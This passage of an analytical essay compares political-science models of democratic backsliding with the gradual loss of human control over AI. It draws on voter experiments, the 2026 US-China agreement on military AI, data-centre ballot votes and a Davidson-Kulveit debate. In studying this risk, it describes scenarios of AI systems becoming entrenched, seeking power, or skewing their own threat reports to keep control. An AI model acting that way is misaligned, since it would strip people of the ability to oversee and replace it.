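Whether the second step is true depends on who is using the AI. Suppose a woman lets an AI assistant book her travel and handle her insurance claims. If she checks everything it does, she loses some time, but nobody she fears gains by it. The second step is true for her, or nearly so, though she may still have a colleague who wants the same promotion and gets more done by not checking.

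An insurance company that pays people to review its AI system's decisions is in a different position, because it may lose customers if a competitor drops human review and cuts its prices. Its managers can tell themselves that the competitor won't hold back even if they do. Whether their fear resembles that of the partisans Braley and colleagues studied depends on the payoffs. In this invented example, the numbers are the company's yearly profits in millions, and the competitor faces the same choice.

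| | Competitor keeps human review | Competitor drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps human review | 10 | 5 |
| Company drops it, and many customers object | 8 | 7 |
| Company drops it, and few customers object | 12 | 7 |

If many customers object, the company is in an assurance game and does best by matching its competitor. It should keep human review if it thinks the competitor is more likely than not to keep it too, so trustworthy information about the competitor's plans could settle its choice. If few customers object, the company is in a prisoner's dilemma. It earns more by dropping review whatever the competitor does, so reassurance doesn't help, even though both companies would earn 10 if they kept review and 7 if they dropped it.

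Facts could calm partisans because their fears were often mistaken, but a company that fears its competitors may be right. But competing companies usually have a government that can regulate them. A law requiring human review throughout the industry would, if enforced, protect companies that wanted to keep human review. Political parties can't rely on this protection to the same extent, because the winning party runs the government.

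States have no government above them, so a general who would like a person to approve every strike may worry that an enemy whose weapons don't wait for approval will fire first. This fear can also spread to the public. In a model by Gratton and Lee, which Grillo and colleagues also review, voters value liberty but worry about shocks such as terrorist attacks and foreign invasions, which only an authoritarian leader can handle. They choose such a leader when they think a shock is likely enough, and he can then censor the news to keep them worried. These voters give up liberty without fearing a domestic party. A government racing a foreign rival could make a similar case against human checks on its AI systems and blame the rival for any control its citizens lost.

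The hopeful argument is therefore strongest for individuals acting on their own. This makes it less reassuring, because firms and governments make many of the decisions that would be hardest to reverse.

### Raising the alarm

Where people really have no opposing side, they have nobody whose job is to tell them what they are losing. Opposition parties employ people to find fault with the government all year round. Grillo and colleagues describe a 2021 model by Miller of when having an opposition helps. In the model, the incumbent may secretly try to secure his hold on power. Voters can't see whether he has, but the opposition receives an imperfect signal and can call on them to mobilise. If they throw him out, the opposition takes over.

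That prize gives the opposition a reason to keep watch, but also a reason to raise false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that incumbents attempt a power grab in 10 of every 100 terms. An honest opposition detects 8 of them and raises a false alarm in 9 of the other 90 terms. Voters who hear its alarm should put the chance of a real power grab at 8 in 17, or 47 percent. But if the opposition raises the alarm every term because it wants the job, voters learn nothing from the alarm, and the chance stays at 10 percent.

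In Miller's model, voters mobilise more readily if they trust the opposition to warn them only when it has evidence, think the evidence is accurate and don't share the incumbent's ideology. Democracy is stable when both sides have a decent chance of winning. An incumbent who is bound to lose a fair election can stay in office only by subverting it, and an opposition that is bound to lose will raise false alarms too often. A public that is very ready to defend democracy can make it less stable, because the opposition is tempted to raise false alarms and the incumbent responds with more attempts to grab power.

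The model has mixed implications for AI. A researcher who warns that people are losing control over an AI system doesn't get to take the system's place, so the public has less reason to suspect her motives. Party loyalty is also less likely to stop people from listening. But fewer people will look for problems if they can't gain power by finding them. Some have other incentives, such as a union that wants to protect its members' jobs or a company that sells a product that is easier to control. Their warnings will probably be patchier than those of an opposition party, which can gain from almost any failure of the government.

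Even a well-organised opposition may keep quiet about some losses of control. In a 2023 model by Howell and colleagues, which Grillo and colleagues summarise, a body that could block an extension of the leader's authority allows it because the body might agree with how he would use the added power in a future emergency. Each extension makes the next one easier. Similarly, a party that hopes to run an automated civil service after the next election might be slow to object to the automation.

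### Mutual restraint

Rivals can restrain each other by threatening to retaliate. Helmke and colleagues modelled this in 2022 with two parties that are equally likely to win a fair election. According to Grillo and colleagues' summary, the party in office can tilt the next election in its favour, for instance by gerrymandering. Each party holds back as long as the other does, but once either cheats, both cheat at every opportunity from then on.

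The threat of retaliation deters cheating only if two conditions hold. The possible gains must not be so large that a party would cheat anyway. Both parties must also be able to cheat to a similar extent, because a party has little to fear from a much weaker opponent.

Firms and states have an opposing side to fear, but an individual who hands decisions to an AI system does not. A rivalry that gives firms and states a reason to abandon human control might also give them a way to preserve it. The talks between the United States and China in November 2026 are an early test of whether it can.

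The US and Chinese governments had already agreed to create a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After the presidents met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said this ruled out launching any major military operation without human involvement, and insisted that competition between the countries would not affect the agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also called the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Earlier that week, the Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

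The agreement is evidence that a race does not make all restraint impossible. The two leaders reached it despite deep mutual suspicion and disagreement about much else. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

But the agreement looks fragile by the standards of Helmke and colleagues' model. It may meet the first condition, since neither government has an obvious interest in letting a machine start a war. But American policy aims to keep the two countries' abilities unequal, which is the opposite of the second condition. Retaliation also requires each side to know when the other has cheated. Gerrymandering is visible on a map, but a foreign government can't easily tell whether a person seriously considered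 a strike or just pressed a button. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The agreement also covers only military decisions, so the rest of the race continues.

### Whether AI will create hostile blocs

People who have no opposing side today may acquire one. Jedlička expects AI to divide societies, which is a large part of why he doubts people would drift passively into disempowerment. He imagines "AI-loyalists" on one side, including AI entrepreneurs and everyone whose living depends on the industry, such as its employees and infrastructure suppliers. The other side would be people who had mainly lost jobs or autonomy to AI. If governments didn't soften these losses by redistributing income or protecting certain roles, they might form a resistance movement and define themselves against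 the loyalists.

His precedents include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when crowds destroyed threshing machines. He concedes that these revolts often had little lasting direct effect. But the workers AI displaces will often be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising, and Hollywood writers have already gone on strike partly over the use of AI. He also relies on reactance, people's tendency to fight for a freedom they feel someone is taking away.

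The hopeful argument depends on people having no opposing side to fear, and hostile blocs would give them one. An organised resistance would watch for losses of control and publicise them, but loyalists might deny or excuse those losses because admitting them would help the resistance. Jedlička offers the blocs as a reason to doubt gradual disempowerment, yet they would also make AI users more like partisan voters.

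American voters provided some evidence on this in November 2026. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures in 10 states that would restrict the construction of data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (Arria, 2026) reports that voters approved 40 of them. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes several measures in Ohio that passed with more than 70 percent of the vote. It also reports that, on the other side, a network of groups linked to Leading the Future spent millions of dollars on races around the country with little success. Leading the Future is a political fund whose major donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

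Jedlička is right that AI can provoke organised resistance and that the industry will organise in return. But these votes don't look like a contest between two hostile halves of society, because the majorities were lopsided and Conserve Ohio, the movement behind many of the Ohio measures, is bipartisan.

This may be partly because a ballot measure asks about one issue, so a Republican who dislikes a proposed data centre can vote against it without helping a Democrat into office. The reluctance to switch parties that Graham and Svolik measured hardly applies. On this reading, the results support the hopeful argument, because people readily imposed limits when they didn't have to help a rival party. The results are weaker evidence about towns in general, since measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised.

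The data centre votes are weaker still as evidence about control over AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists concerns about electricity costs, local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises anger over utility costs and pollution. Somebody could vote against a data centre for any of these reasons and still use a chatbot at home.

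Some people did see an opponent in these votes. In *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, Mansoor (2026) presents them as a fight against "tech oligarchs". But fear of an already powerful AI company affects people differently from fear of a rival party. Partisans tolerate a norm-breaker because they fear the people who would replace him, whereas people who fear the company building the data centres have a reason to restrain it.

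That could change if the issue becomes partisan. Ruddock reports that Democrats campaigned heavily on data centres in Texas, and that the Democrats who won the governorships of Georgia and Maine had called for a pause in construction. She cautions, however, that a single issue rarely decides such races. If restricting data centres becomes a Democratic cause, Republicans who favour restrictions can still vote for a local measure, but in elections for governor they will have to choose between the restrictions and their party.

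## Erosion with and without an incumbent

Voters who tolerate norm-breaking can usually name the politician responsible, but people who are losing control over AI may find that nobody in particular is taking it from them. Grillo and colleagues avoid the common term "democratic erosion" because it suggests a spontaneous process, whereas every theory they review assumes that people with goals drive backsliding. If nobody drives the loss of control over AI, theories about ambitious politicians may do little to explain it.

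### Three players

Grillo and colleagues fit these theories into a single model with three players. The incumbent decides whether to attempt a change that weakens democracy, and how large to make it. The restrainer, such as a court, the opposition or leading members of the incumbent's own party, decides whether to try to block the change. The electorate then decides whether to keep supporting the incumbent.

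If the change goes through, it can give the incumbent a wider choice of policies. If he could previously move policy by up to z in either direction, a change of size r lets him move it by up to z + r. A successful change can also make him more likely to stay in office after voters have turned against him.

The restrainer pays a cost c if she fights, and she wins with probability q. Suppose that the change would cost her L. If she does nothing, she loses L. If she fights, she loses c + (1 − q)L on average, so fighting is worthwhile only if

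qL > c

This condition helps explain why small steps work so well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she wins half her fights, loses 2 each time she fights, and would lose 10 if the court were packed. She fights an attempt to pack the court all at once, because half of 10 is more than 2. But if the incumbent packs it in five steps that each take 2 from her, and she judges each step separately, half of 2 is only 1, so she never fights and loses the full 10.

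She can avoid this by treating the first step as the start of a series. That is reasonable when the same ambitious man will choose the next four steps. It is harder to justify when one company drops one human check, because other companies will make the later decisions for their own reasons. To object in time, she would have to predict what many organisations with similar incentives will do.

### What an incumbent adds to the danger

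In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) calls it executive aggrandizement when elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one by one. They act legally, through a vote or a decree, so they can present each change as the will of the people. Although Bermeo writes that democracies "erode", she defines backsliding as something that state actors do.

An incumbent can order the steps so that each makes the next easier. In Ecuador, President Rafael Correa first won a referendum on electing an assembly to write a new constitution. He then persuaded the assembly to send Congress into permanent recess and take over its work. New rules followed on licensing parties, drawing districts and allocating seats, and in 2013 his party won 73 percent of the seats. That was enough to amend the constitution, and in December 2015 the legislature voted to abolish presidential term limits.

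In Turkey, the changes to the courts came in a similar order. A 2010 referendum gave the president the power to name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister more power over the body that appoints and disciplines judges, and within six months the government had removed more than 3,000 judges.

Bermeo thinks such changes meet only scattered resistance because many are too technical to provoke mass protests. The judges and journalists who do object are easy to dismiss as special interests. The same could be true of automation, which tends to be technical and to affect one profession at a time.

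Incumbents can also hide what they want. In a model by Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2025), citizens can't tell whether a reforming government only wants to change policy or wants power for its own sake. Grillo and colleagues call the second type a closet autocrat. Both types may propose the same reform, the most extensive one that citizens will accept. Citizens who like the government's policies accept more extensive reforms, and some later regret it. Citizens can therefore bring about backsliding even though they all oppose authoritarian rule.

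### Fear and relief

A cleverer tactic exploits people's dislike of norm-breaking. Grillo and Prato, in *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, describe an incumbent who challenges a democratic norm, frightens the public and then partly backs down. More people support him than before because they are relieved that he didn't go further.

In their model, citizens judge the incumbent partly by comparing what he does with what they expected. After he has challenged a norm, a citizen supports him if

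θ + (θ − 1) × [d + η(d − e)] ≥ 0

Here θ is how much she likes the direction of his policies, d is how far he ends up going, and e is how far people expected him to go once he challenged the norm. The weight η is how much relief or disappointment matters to her. If he never challenges the norm, she supports him whenever θ is at least 0.

Suppose that citizens' values of θ are spread evenly from −2 to 2, with e = 0.8 and η = 1. An incumbent who respects the norm has 50 percent support. If he challenges it and goes all the way (d = 1), his support falls to 36 percent. If he instead stops at d = 0.3, his support rises to 56 percent. Without the relief, stopping there would have left him with 44 percent, so the tactic works only because people feared something worse.

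Grillo and Prato see this pattern in Boris Johnson's suspension of the British Parliament in 2019. His net approval rating fell from −7 percent in late July to −18 percent in mid-September. After the Supreme Court ruled the suspension unlawful and Johnson promised to respect the ruling, his rating rose to +2 percent by the end of October. But he also agreed a new Brexit deal with the European Union that October, which could explain the recovery just as well.

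An experiment in Yeung's *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding* (2025) gives more reason for doubt. Yeung asked 4,234 Americans to imagine a governor who shared their party and policy views. They read about six of his actions, one at a time, and after each said whether they would vote to remove him in a recall election. When the governor began with the most serious violation, 52 percent voted to remove him immediately, compared with 30 percent when he began with the mildest. Over the whole sequence, respondents who saw the violations become milder were 32 percent more likely to remove him at any given point than those who saw them become more serious.

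If lowered expectations protected leaders, starting with the worst violation should have helped the governor. But he never backed down and went on to commit milder violations, so the experiment is only a loose test of fear and relief. It is better evidence for the common suspicion that a would-be autocrat does best by starting with minor violations.

An AI company could try fear and relief, for example by announcing that customers will no longer be able to appeal to a person and then restoring appeals for the most serious cases. But this tactic requires someone to plan the retreat. If a thousand companies each drop appeals to save money, none of them is trying to manage people's expectations, so the people who deal with them face one less danger.

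### Someone to remove

An incumbent also gives people someone to oppose. Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. Officials respect limits only when it is in their interest, which depends on whether citizens would act together against a violation.

Suppose a country has 100 citizens, its leader falls if 40 of them protest, and nobody will protest unless she expects at least 39 others to join her. Everyone could stay at home indefinitely, even if they all wanted him gone. If he cancels an election, each citizen sees it and knows that the others have seen it too, so each has reason to expect others to protest. Automating an office's paperwork doesn't give people a shared signal like this.

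Something similar happened in Istanbul in 2019. Turkey's ruling party narrowly lost the mayoral election and had the result annulled. The same two candidates ran again in June, and the opposition's Ekrem İmamoğlu won by a much larger margin. Grillo and colleagues summarise research by Svolik suggesting that relatively few of the ruling party's voters switched sides. Changes in turnout mattered more, as more opposition voters came out and some government supporters stayed at home.

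People can also hold repeated violations against one person. Graham and Svolik's respondents judged one violation at a time, while Yeung's saw the same governor commit six. By the end, more than 80 percent had voted at least once to remove him, although he was on their side. This figure partly reflects how readily people remove an imaginary governor, since 60 percent voted to remove him when his actions were controversial but not undemocratic. Still, the difference of about 21 percentage points suggests that many people who would tolerate one violation would object to a series.

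Yeung's respondents also didn't have to elect a rival to remove the governor, which probably made them stricter. People who insist on control over AI are in a similar position if they have no opposing side to fear. But they would find it harder to keep track of the total number of offences. If six companies each remove one human check, they do as much damage as one company that removes six, but each has committed only one small offence.

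*Democracy in Trouble* compares democracies that survived a would-be autocrat with similar ones that didn't. In those that survived, the incumbent made serious errors, such as major policy blunders, and lost office. The political scientist Javier Corrales, interviewed in ECPS's *Prof. Corrales*, points out that backsliding leaders usually keep holding elections, and voters can still defeat them even when the elections are heavily rigged. When many organisations are responsible for the erosion, one of them can blunder and reverse course, as Klarna did, without changing what the others do.

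### Diffuse erosion

Diffuse erosion is a loss produced by many decisions that nobody directs or coordinates, and that nobody makes in order to cause the loss. A person isn't aiming at the loss if she would have made the same decision had it contributed nothing to the loss. She may still foresee it. For example, a manager who automates to cut costs is taking part in diffuse erosion even if she knows that automation is weakening people's control over the economy.

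A closet autocrat's programme can look like gradual automation from outside, because both consist of small, defensible steps. One way to tell them apart is to see what happens when someone blocks a step. If a court stops an incumbent from appointing friendly judges, he may lower the retirement age to replace older ones. But other hospitals don't automate their admissions to make up for one that a regulator has stopped from doing so.

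Diffuse erosion also differs from shared responsibility. The political theorist Dennis Thompson used the phrase "problem of many hands" to describe how hard it is to say who is to blame for a decision when many officials contribute to it. A committee that votes unanimously to abolish human review has this problem, but the loss isn't diffuse, because the members intended it. Diffuse erosion usually creates the same problem, and everyone involved can also honestly deny wanting the result.

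### A hundred offices

A hypothetical government has a hundred offices, each of which gives one kind of approval, such as for fire safety or drainage. Every application needs approval from five offices, which vary by application. One after another, the directors find that software makes decisions as well as their clerks do and much faster. The law requires each office to decide carefully, but it doesn't require a person to make the decision, because nobody imagined an alternative when it was written. Over several years, all hundred offices automate their step without breaking any rules.

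If every combination of five offices is equally common, the share of applications that no person ever sees rises like this:

| Offices that have automated | Applications that no person sees |
|---|---|
| 50 | 3% |
| 80 | 32% |
| 90 | 58% |
| 99 | 95% |
| 100 | 100% |

The first fifty directors can truthfully say that people still see almost every application. The last director removes people from only the final 5 percent, and can point out that the other 95 percent were already handled without them. At no point does anyone decide that the government should approve applications without human involvement.

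If a minister had wanted this outcome to get her friends' applications approved without questions, she would have started with the offices that refused them most often. She might have hidden the figures in the table, and if a court had ordered one office to bring back its clerks, she would have tried to send applications elsewhere. The hundred directors do none of this. If thirteen of them went back to human approval, a person would again see about half of all applications, and the other directors would have no reason to interfere.

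On the other hand, the public could vote the minister out. Removing any one director would change little, and her replacement would find the same software just as attractive. The remedy for diffuse erosion is more likely to be a rule, in this case one requiring a person to approve every application at some stage.

Voters' tolerance matters because it gives an incumbent room to go further, and his ambition leads him to do so. In the example, the price and quality of the software drive each further loss of control instead. If the software became expensive, the process might stop even though nobody had punished anyone. The third step of the voter comparison, that small losses accumulate until they are hard to undo, therefore needs a different explanation for AI, which findings about voters can't provide.

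The contrast with politics is only partial, because incumbents also respond to incentives. Bermeo notes that each of Correa's three elected predecessors had been driven from office early, so he had reason to protect himself from the institutions that had removed them. She concludes that changing leaders' incentives can reverse backsliding. Changing incentives is also the natural remedy when erosion happens without a leader.

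### Whether the loss of control over AI is diffuse

Kulveit and his co-authors think people could lose control over AI in roughly the way the hundred offices did. Companies and governments that rely on AI would outcompete those that rely on people, and the economy, the state and culture would each push the others in the same direction.

The researcher Tom Davidson disagrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. He argues that the most convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI (systems that don't reliably pursue what people want) or end with a few people holding most of the power. A reader of the original paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, raised much the same objection after it was posted on the forum LessWrong.

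Davidson accepts that people would stop earning wages, but says that some would still own capital, which their AI systems could invest for them, and that governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. He also accepts that states might neglect citizens whose work they no longer needed. He doubts that the people at the top would lose control too. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and by his count dozens of people run them. If their AI systems were truthful and aligned, those people would hear that they were about to lose power, and they would be few enough to agree on how to prevent it. Davidson guesses that everyone losing control despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

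Kulveit replied that much depends on what "aligned" means. He thinks people could still lose control if it means that AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He also rejected the picture of dozens of people controlling states and large corporations. He said the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than it serves her, and he expects an institution's AI systems to be aligned to the institution. Davidson asked why the people in charge wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals.

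Another co-author answered that they might see it coming and accept it. A leader might take a deal that made her rich and powerful for a hundred years and then left everything to her AI. Once some leaders took such deals, others would have to take them to keep up. Cooperation would also be hard, since rivals who could all gain from an agreement may still fight over how to divide the gains. Davidson thought this story relied on misalignment, because a leader with an aligned AI could hand control to a system that represented her interests. The co-author disagreed and suggested that people might knowingly build AI systems that seek power, even if they knew how to build safer ones.

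Davidson also tried to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of senior people who would all have to agree. Each bloc's AI might be unable to check whether another's would keep a promise, because that would require inspecting the other AI's training data and code, and no bloc would give a rival's unchecked AI that access. People might also come to prefer AI systems that played down the danger. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, though he still thought such large changes unlikely.

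Much of the argument is about whether the last few dozen powerful people would lose control along with everybody else. That matters less for the voter comparison, which is about how ordinary people would respond. The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what would happen to ordinary people. Davidson finds it much more plausible that markets, competition and cultural change could disempower most people while the owners of capital and AI stayed in control, without having set out to seize power. Most people's loss would still be diffuse by the definition above, even though a few people gained from it.

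Whether anyone stays in control affects how people could respond. If a few owners and officials keep their power, citizens can make demands of them, and those owners and officials could choose to reverse course. But if Kulveit is right that leaders increasingly serve their institutions, replacing them may achieve little.

### How kings lost power

Both sides have looked to the history of kings for evidence. Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, asks how monarchs who began with absolute power ended up as figureheads. Kulveit's example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in how these bodies worked and could spend the money they collected. The agency still collects money in his name, but he no longer decides what happens to it. Kulveit suggests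 that people could similarly keep formal authority over AI without having real control.

A critic in the discussion of Davidson's notes objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. James II was overthrown for trying something similar, and his successor accepted tighter limits. After the French executed Louis XVI, British monarchs had good reason to agree when Parliament asked for more power. On this reading, the closest parallel would be AI systems seizing a few countries by force and the others then surrendering peacefully.

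The critic conceded that persuasion played a part. The best writers were mostly commoners, and kings and aristocrats who read them sometimes came to believe in sharing power. AI systems that produced most of the world's writing might persuade people in a similar way. But few writers could match Voltaire, and AI could make it easy to produce equally engaging arguments for keeping people in charge. Another participant doubted the starting point, because medieval kings had depended heavily on their nobles and had never been as powerful as they claimed.

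The critic is right that Parliament wanted the king's powers and fought for them at the decisive moments, so the monarchy is a poor example of diffuse erosion. Kulveit's narrower point still holds, because the customs service shows that an office can keep its name and ceremonies long after its power has moved elsewhere. That doesn't explain how the power was lost, and British monarchs made their peaceful concessions after people had shown what would happen to a king who refused.

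### AI companies as incumbents

The companies that build AI are the most likely candidates for the role of incumbent. There are few of them, the public knows their names, and their leaders make deliberate choices. Grillo and colleagues note that the constraints backsliding weakens include rules about who can demand information from a leader and who can block his decisions. AI companies don't hold elected office, but outsiders can constrain them in similar ways, for instance by auditing their systems or ordering them to withdraw one.

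A company behaves much like an incumbent when it lobbies to abolish audits to escape scrutiny, but not when it sells the hundred offices software they want, even if it profits from every clerk who leaves. The same company may do both, so it makes more sense to ask whether a particular act was aimed at weakening people's control than whether AI companies in general are incumbents.

Companies may also conceal losses of control without any plan to gain power. In the scenario Davidson constructed against his own view, developers do less and less research into what people lose when AI takes over decisions, because the results make the developers look bad and customers aren't interested. The public would be as badly informed as if a closet autocrat had suppressed the research, but an investigator looking for a plot wouldn't find one.

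Where a company does act like an incumbent, the lessons from politics are more useful. People can blame it, record what it has done and organise against it. Removing it is harder, since it faces no election and can survive losing many customers. A government can still restrict it, so elected politicians are the natural people to pressure.

Diffuse erosion could also make later erosion by an incumbent easier. Suppose the hundred offices all bought their software from the same supplier. Whoever ran the supplier, or could give it orders, would then control every approval in the country, though none of the directors had intended this. A minister who wanted favours for her friends could get them by having the software changed, whereas before she would have needed the cooperation of clerks in many offices, some of whom would have refused or talked to a journalist.

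## Trading democracy for benefits other than party

Voters who excuse norm-breaking because they fear a rival party are a poor guide to how people will act when they have no rival to fear. But people may also give up democratic principles for benefits that have little to do with party, such as competent government, a higher income or protection from crime. If they do, the voter comparison does not depend on an opposing side, and the "other goods" in its second premise could include what AI offers.

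### Leaders who are good enough to keep

In *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, Luo and Przeworski (2023) ask how small steps can lead to a catastrophe before the people it will harm react. The question would also fit in the literature on gradual disempowerment. Their answer starts with voters who want democracy only so that they can replace bad leaders.

In Grillo and colleagues' model, voters share one ideal policy, and the incumbent's policy is some way to one side of it. A new challenger appears before each election, who either wants exactly what the voters want or is an extremist on the other side and worse for them than the incumbent. If the incumbent tilts future elections in his favour while facing an extremist, voters have to choose between better policy now and the power to pick a better leader later.

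In a simplified example with invented numbers, voters look ahead ten terms, and re-electing the incumbent now would make him impossible to remove. Each term, their loss is the square of the leader's distance from their ideal. The incumbent is 0.5 away, so keeping him means a loss of 0.25 a term, or 2.5 over ten terms. The challenger is 1 away, which means a loss of 1 a term. If they elect the challenger, they keep free elections, and each later term brings a 20 percent chance of an ideal candidate, whom they would elect and keep. Their expected total loss is then about 4.5, so they re-elect the incumbent.

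If the chance of an ideal candidate were 50 percent, voters would lose only about 2 by voting the incumbent out, so they would do it. They would also vote him out if the chance were 20 percent and he were 0.8 away, because they would then lose 6.4 by keeping him.

The voters who keep the incumbent understand that they are losing the power to replace him, but they would lose more by using that power than it is worth to them. Luo and Przeworski call this route to backsliding "populism" and the other route "polarization". In polarization, voters dislike the incumbent so much that they oppose him whoever the challenger is, so he can stay in office only by rigging elections. In the model, democracy is safe only when voters find politicians neither very attractive nor very unattractive.

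The populist route has a plausible parallel in AI, although this is an inference. The incumbent is like an AI system that already does a job, and the challengers are like the human workers and rival systems that could replace it. Tilting an election is like making that system harder to replace. For example, a hospital that hasn't overruled its scheduling software in three years may let go of the two employees who could. People can be tempted to entrench a system this way without being loyal to anyone, and the temptation grows as AI improves.

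The parallel may understate the value of being able to replace a leader or an AI system. The incumbent in the model never changes his policy, but a real leader may get worse once voters can't remove him, and an AI system may perform worse when its supplier updates it or conditions change. If the incumbent's policy in the example moved from 0.5 to 0.9, voters' loss would rise from 0.25 to 0.81 a term. People who thought about this risk would give up more to keep an alternative, much as they buy insurance.

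### Safety and the supply of news

In *Liberty, Security, and Accountability*, Gratton and Lee (2022) work out when voters will give up liberty for safety. Each year a voter chooses between a liberal government, which obeys the constitution, and an illiberal one, which doesn't. The liberal government gives her liberty worth L. It also leaves her exposed to shocks that only an illiberal government could handle, each of which would cost her S. She chooses the illiberal government if

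(chance of a shock) × S ≥ L + δA

Here A is what she expects to lose in later years because an illiberal government will censor the news, and δ is how much next year matters to her compared with this year.

She judges the chance of a shock from the news. Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is 1, S is 10, shocks come in 20 percent of years, and an uncensored press is right 90 percent of the time. The press would report calm in 74 years out of 100. After such a report, the chance of a shock is below 3 percent, so protection is worth only 0.27 to her and she would rather have her liberty.

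But suppose she has already elected an illiberal government during a scare, and it now suppresses every report. Without news, she has to assume the usual risk of 20 percent, which makes protection worth 2. If δ is 0.5, the right-hand side is at most 1.43, so she keeps the government permanently for its protection, even though she knows it is censoring the news.

If the usual risk were lower, total censorship wouldn't be enough to keep the government in office. The government would have to let some accurate news through, and would sometimes lose office as a result.

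Gratton and Lee suggest that their model also fits a business owner who hires a professional manager. The manager handles reorganisations and new markets better than she could, but he also decides what she hears about whether the business still needs him. She can take back control at any time, but she then risks facing the next crisis without him. An AI system that both protected a company's network and wrote its reports on threats would put the company in a similar position. Its reports could overstate the threats even if the system had no wish to keep its job. Its supplier might have designed it to report every possible threat because customers complain more about missed attacks than about false alarms.

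In the model, checks on an illiberal government slow its move toward full autocracy, but they can also make voters more willing to elect such a government. Similarly, an emergency off-switch might encourage people to give AI more control than they would without one.

Gratton and Lee point to surveys in established democracies as evidence that the trade is real. People who worry more about physical and economic threats tend to consider civil rights less important and are more likely to want a strong leader who needn't bother with parliament. This is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that fear changed their minds.

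### Concessions that become the new minimum

Courts may also let politicians take more authority for the sake of safety. *Executive Absolutism* (Howell, Shepsle and Wolton, 2020) models how much authority, on a scale from 0 to 1, a politician can gain by repeatedly claiming more when a court can refuse her. The court can never take back authority it has accepted, and once it refuses a claim, her authority stays permanently at the last level it accepted.

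Suppose the court wants her authority to be 0.3 in quiet times, has already allowed 0.4, and now faces her claim to 0.42. The court's loss in any year is the square of the difference between her authority and the level the court wants that year. If it accepts the claim in a quiet year, that year's loss rises only from 0.01 to 0.0144. If it refuses, she will still have 0.4 in an emergency when the court wants her to have full authority (1), and its loss that year will be 0.36.

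The politician can always claim so little new authority that accepting the claim does almost no harm this year, while being unprepared for an emergency would do significant harm. Howell and colleagues prove that the court therefore always accepts some further claim, even though it foresees that more will follow, and that the politician eventually acquires complete authority. Elections don't prevent this unless she is so likely to lose office that she fears what her successor would do with the added power.

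Early restraint doesn't give lasting protection either. A court that has conceded little authority has more to fear from an emergency, so it may concede a lot when one arrives. In the model, a politician who starts with less authority can overtake one who starts with more.

These conclusions rest on the strong assumptions that a sufficiently extreme emergency is always possible, however unlikely, and that the court can never withdraw what it has granted. Making refusals less final doesn't change the main result. Still, the abstract of the 2023 version by Howell and colleagues describes the accumulation of power more cautiously, as "often persistent".

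The argument doesn't depend on party, so it could also apply to a regulator who decides how much work hospitals may hand over to AI. She might accept each small increase in what they hand over because she wants the technology available in the next pandemic. Unlike a court in the model, though, a regulator can usually withdraw a permission. She would lose that power in practice only once the hospitals had nobody left who could do the work without AI.

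### Competent rule-breakers

In these models, people could lose democracy even without partisanship if they valued competence or safety enough. In *Does Competence Make Citizens Tolerate Undemocratic Behavior?*, Frederiksen (2022) tested how much competence matters. More than 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Czech Republic, Mexico and South Korea each saw ten pairs of invented candidates and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to support each candidate. The candidates varied in competence, and some had violated democratic principles.

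A violation reduced support for competent candidates about as much as for incompetent ones, although Frederiksen had expected people to punish competent candidates less. However, competence increased support whether or not candidates had broken the rules, by about half a point from the lowest level of competence to the highest. In all five countries, respondents preferred competent candidates who broke the rules to incompetent ones who kept them.

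In *Direct Replication and Additional Sensitivity and Robustness Analyses for Frederiksen (2022)*, Brailey, Hepplewhite and Moser (2023) reanalysed Frederiksen's data and confirmed the results, which held when they dropped inattentive respondents and when they used only each person's first two choices. Among the least competent candidates, about 26 percent of respondents were "very unlikely" to support one who had respected democratic principles, and 30 percent were "very unlikely" to support one who hadn't. Among the most competent, the figures were 16 and 20 percent. Competence therefore made a difference of 10 points and the violation a difference of 4. This comparison makes competence look more important, though, because it sets the widest possible gap in competence against a single, incremental violation.

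The results suggest that competence works differently from party loyalty. Graham and Svolik's respondents minded a violation less when their own party committed it. Frederiksen's seem to have minded it just as much when the candidate was competent, but they had another reason to support him. If the usefulness of AI works like competence, people will still mind losing control even while they accept it. They should then be easier to win back than partisans, because they would have no reason to refuse an equally useful system that left them in control.

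Better alternatives may not be enough, however. In another experiment, which Grillo and colleagues describe, Frederiksen gave English voters a third party to turn to when the governing party manipulated elections. Some voters who would have switched to the main opposition chose the third party instead, but the total number who left the governing party didn't rise.

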